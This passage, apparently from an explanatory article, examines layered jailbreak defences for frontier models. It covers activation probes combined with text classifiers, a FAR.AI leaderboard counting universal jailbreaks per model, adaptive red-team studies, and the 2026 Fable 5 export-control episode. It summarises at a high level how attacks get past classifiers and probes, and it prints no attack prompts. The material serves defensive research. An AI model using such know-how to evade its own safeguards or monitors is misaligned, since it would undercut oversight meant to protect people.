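*q*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

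where *s*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, and the sum covers all positions in the conversation. With scores of −2, 0 and 4 at three positions, the weights are about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. In a harmful conversation, the probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided it recognises the harm later. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting penalises a confident false alarm heavily.

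Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations from human testers whose work was not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat requests. The probe stopped more attacks than the small external classifier and almost as many as the larger one. Its attack success rate (ASR) was about 1.4% when it read all the layers and higher when it read fewer. It also flagged more harmless science questions, a drawback that the refusal rate on WildChat would hardly show.

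### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Combining the probe with the larger external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, even though the probe needs almost no extra compute. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how each system ranked the jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness, the two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger one. Classifiers that read the same text apparently tend to make the same mistakes, while the probe uses Claude's internal representations of the conversation.

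The final system adds the scores together as

*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

If a disguised request gets −1 from the text classifier but 3 from the probe, the combined score is 1.2, which might be enough to block it. A second text classifier that shared the first one's blind spot would also give a negative score, so averaging the two would not help.

The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, so an attack that lowers the probe's score below the threshold never reaches the classifier. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the model's output. The 7,000 test conversations can't confirm this, because the people who wrote them weren't attacking the probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe on a small open model blocked none of the attacks designed with it in mind. Claude's users can't read its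 activations, which should make such an attack harder, but that protection comes as much from secrecy as from the probe.

Anthropic says the production probe builds on the company's interpretability research, and the idea that a model's activations carry readable information about harm comes from that field. But engineers trained the probe on the same conversations as the external classifiers, using labels from another classifier, without first establishing which internal change makes a jailbreak succeed. The probe shows that activations are useful for filtering, but it doesn't show that stopping a jailbreak requires understanding it.

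### Results in production

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, and adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

Most of the 87% drop that Anthropic reports from the original refusal rate of 0.38% didn't come from the redesign. When Cunningham and colleagues re-ran the 2025 design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-stage version 0.036%, both slightly less than the final system. Adding the probe mainly reduced the computing needed. The refusal figures come from different periods and models, so the small differences among them may mean little.

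Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but even if testers found a universal jailbreak every 580 hours on average, a campaign of this length would find none about 5% of the time.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the UK AI Security Institute later used an automated method to find universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have developed specific countermeasures. Because better classifiers alone may not be enough, the institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each conversation separately. Monitoring across requests is another system-level repair, and it would be of little use to a developer who looked only at what a single prompt does inside the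 model.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Outside tests make it possible to compare companies. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested leading models with attacks assembled from 67 published or adapted techniques. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

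| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, because up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work even though 1,000 random tries all failed. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

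The differences are too large to be explained by judging errors. People checked 600 replies and found that the automatic judge had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks may be higher than the table shows.

Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. This is what one would expect from safeguards built separately for each subject, whereas a repair to a cause shared by all jailbreaks should have helped in every domain.

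The most robust models seem to be the product of sustained work on defences. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been improving layered defences for more than a year. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies also credits investment in safeguards. A model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies reports that his team had jailbroken every leading model it tested, although doing so was getting harder.

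Timm and colleagues advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning, its activations, and its input and output text, so that one layer can catch what another misses. The reasoning can expose a harmful plan when the reply is encoded or translated, and activation monitors may detect harm that a text filter can't. They also recommend turning every jailbreak that testers find into a template for later tests, which applies the logic of patching to evaluation.

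Their tests used fixed attacks, so Fable 5's clean result doesn't rule out that other attacks could work. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model that rewrote its prompts after each refusal. The most successful kind of attack worked on 5.0% of harmful requests to Fable 5, 8.5% to Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. At least four of five judge models had to confirm each success. Most successes came within one or two rewrites, so a longer search would have added little. These figures count single answers across many categories of harm, so they don't contradict the finding that no one strategy unlocked a whole domain.

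### The government response of June 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how a developer patches a leading model under pressure, and how much can depend on where the developer draws the line between harmful and harmless. Export controls came three days after the model's release. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, linked them to a jailbreak that Amazon had found.

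The government treated the model as a national security risk. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how a flaw could be exploited, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could do that. This is Anthropic's account, and the government hasn't published a technical case.

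Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and says the reported technique got into the margin without reaching the abilities the classifiers mainly exist to protect. The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so at most it is evidence about the easiest grade of unseen attack. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions very strong.

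The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them, and Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity. In *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, Gold (2026) quotes a procurement law specialist who objected to "the absence of any meaningful process".

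Anthropic then drafted its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes rating a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. None of these requires knowing why the jailbreak works. Knowing the cause would mainly help in estimating the repair time, which can raise the final rating.

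In June, Fable 5 was taken offline because of a method for getting it to find vulnerabilities. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the newer model was allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, although it was still not allowed to develop exploits. Tracing a mechanism can explain how a prompt got past a safeguard, but people have to decide whether the safeguard should have blocked the request.

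### How developers say they fix jailbreaks

Anthropic's public descriptions of its repairs mostly concern classifiers and the boundaries they enforce. Its September system card reports a wide safety margin for cybersecurity while the company works to make its classifiers more robust, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms, partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. A drop in false alarms can therefore come from a looser rule as well as from a better classifier.

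The system card includes an analysis of the model's internals as part of its assessment of whether the model itself behaves as intended. The analysis helps to judge how reliable that assessment is. This doesn't rule out that similar methods are used to repair jailbreaks.

Developers also need to see attacks to patch against them. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this had a real downside. For Fable 5.1, it announced a system that stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls, and said eligible customers could avoid retention until the system is ready. Tracing a jailbreak would require at least as much access to data, because engineers have to rerun the prompt.

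OpenAI describes a similar mixture. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse, and extended its coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated testing had found. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more effort into the model's own training. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold.

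OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques but doesn't explain them in detail. They could be adversarial training, something based on a traced cause, or both. In the Astra system card, OpenAI also describes a cycle of finding jailbreaks, fixing them and testing the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. These regression tests are a sensible check that earlier fixes still work, but they cover only known attacks. New rounds of automated attacks give some evidence about other attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't seem to come just from refusing more.

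For Google, the leaderboard measures how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards fail, but not how the company repairs them.

Outside researchers find many of the problems. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped both developers address them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. If so, better reporting might shorten exposure more than a faster method of repair would, as in the worked example where slow detection added ten days to every attack.

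### What layered defences hide

None of these accounts describes a developer fixing a particular jailbreak by tracing its cause inside the model. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because companies have good reasons to keep such details private and often announce the result of a repair without describing how they made it.

Some measures may not be visible to users. Willison (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's plan to limit Fable 5's usefulness for developing competing models without telling the user. The possible methods included changing the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model and steering its activations. The plan wasn't aimed at jailbreaks and Anthropic later withdrew it, but it shows that a company can steer a deployed model's activations without outsiders being able to tell from the model's replies.

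Even with a full list of the layers, a test of the whole system can't show which of them did the work. Suppose an attack has to get past the model's refusals, a probe and a text classifier, with chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. If the layers fail independently, the overall ASR is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

An attack success rate (ASR) of 1% could mean that the model and the probe each stop 90% of attacks and the classifier stops none, or that the classifier stops 99% and the other two stop none. Even knowing each layer's ASR wouldn't be enough to predict the total, because real layers don't fail independently. For example, an attack that fools one text classifier is more likely to fool another.

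OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of cyber jailbreaks, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in cybersecurity or any other domain. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two sets of attacks differed and a universal jailbreak has to succeed on most requests. But one plausible explanation is that the classifiers around the model blocked much of what it would have answered.

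For the same reason, the leaderboard can't show whether diagnosis works better than retraining. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the developers of the first two say they use activation monitors. Those developers also have years of experience, large collections of past attacks and several other safeguards. Fable 5 had an especially wide safety margin, and the leaderboard ranks models by their resistance to attack, not by how many harmless requests they refuse.

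A developer could separate these effects by switching off one layer at a time and running the same attacks again, while holding over-refusal constant. Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this by comparing the probe, the external classifiers and their combinations. Their comparison supports adding a probe to a text classifier. Testing whether diagnosis adds anything more would require comparing the production probe with one built from a traced cause, and no company has published such a test.
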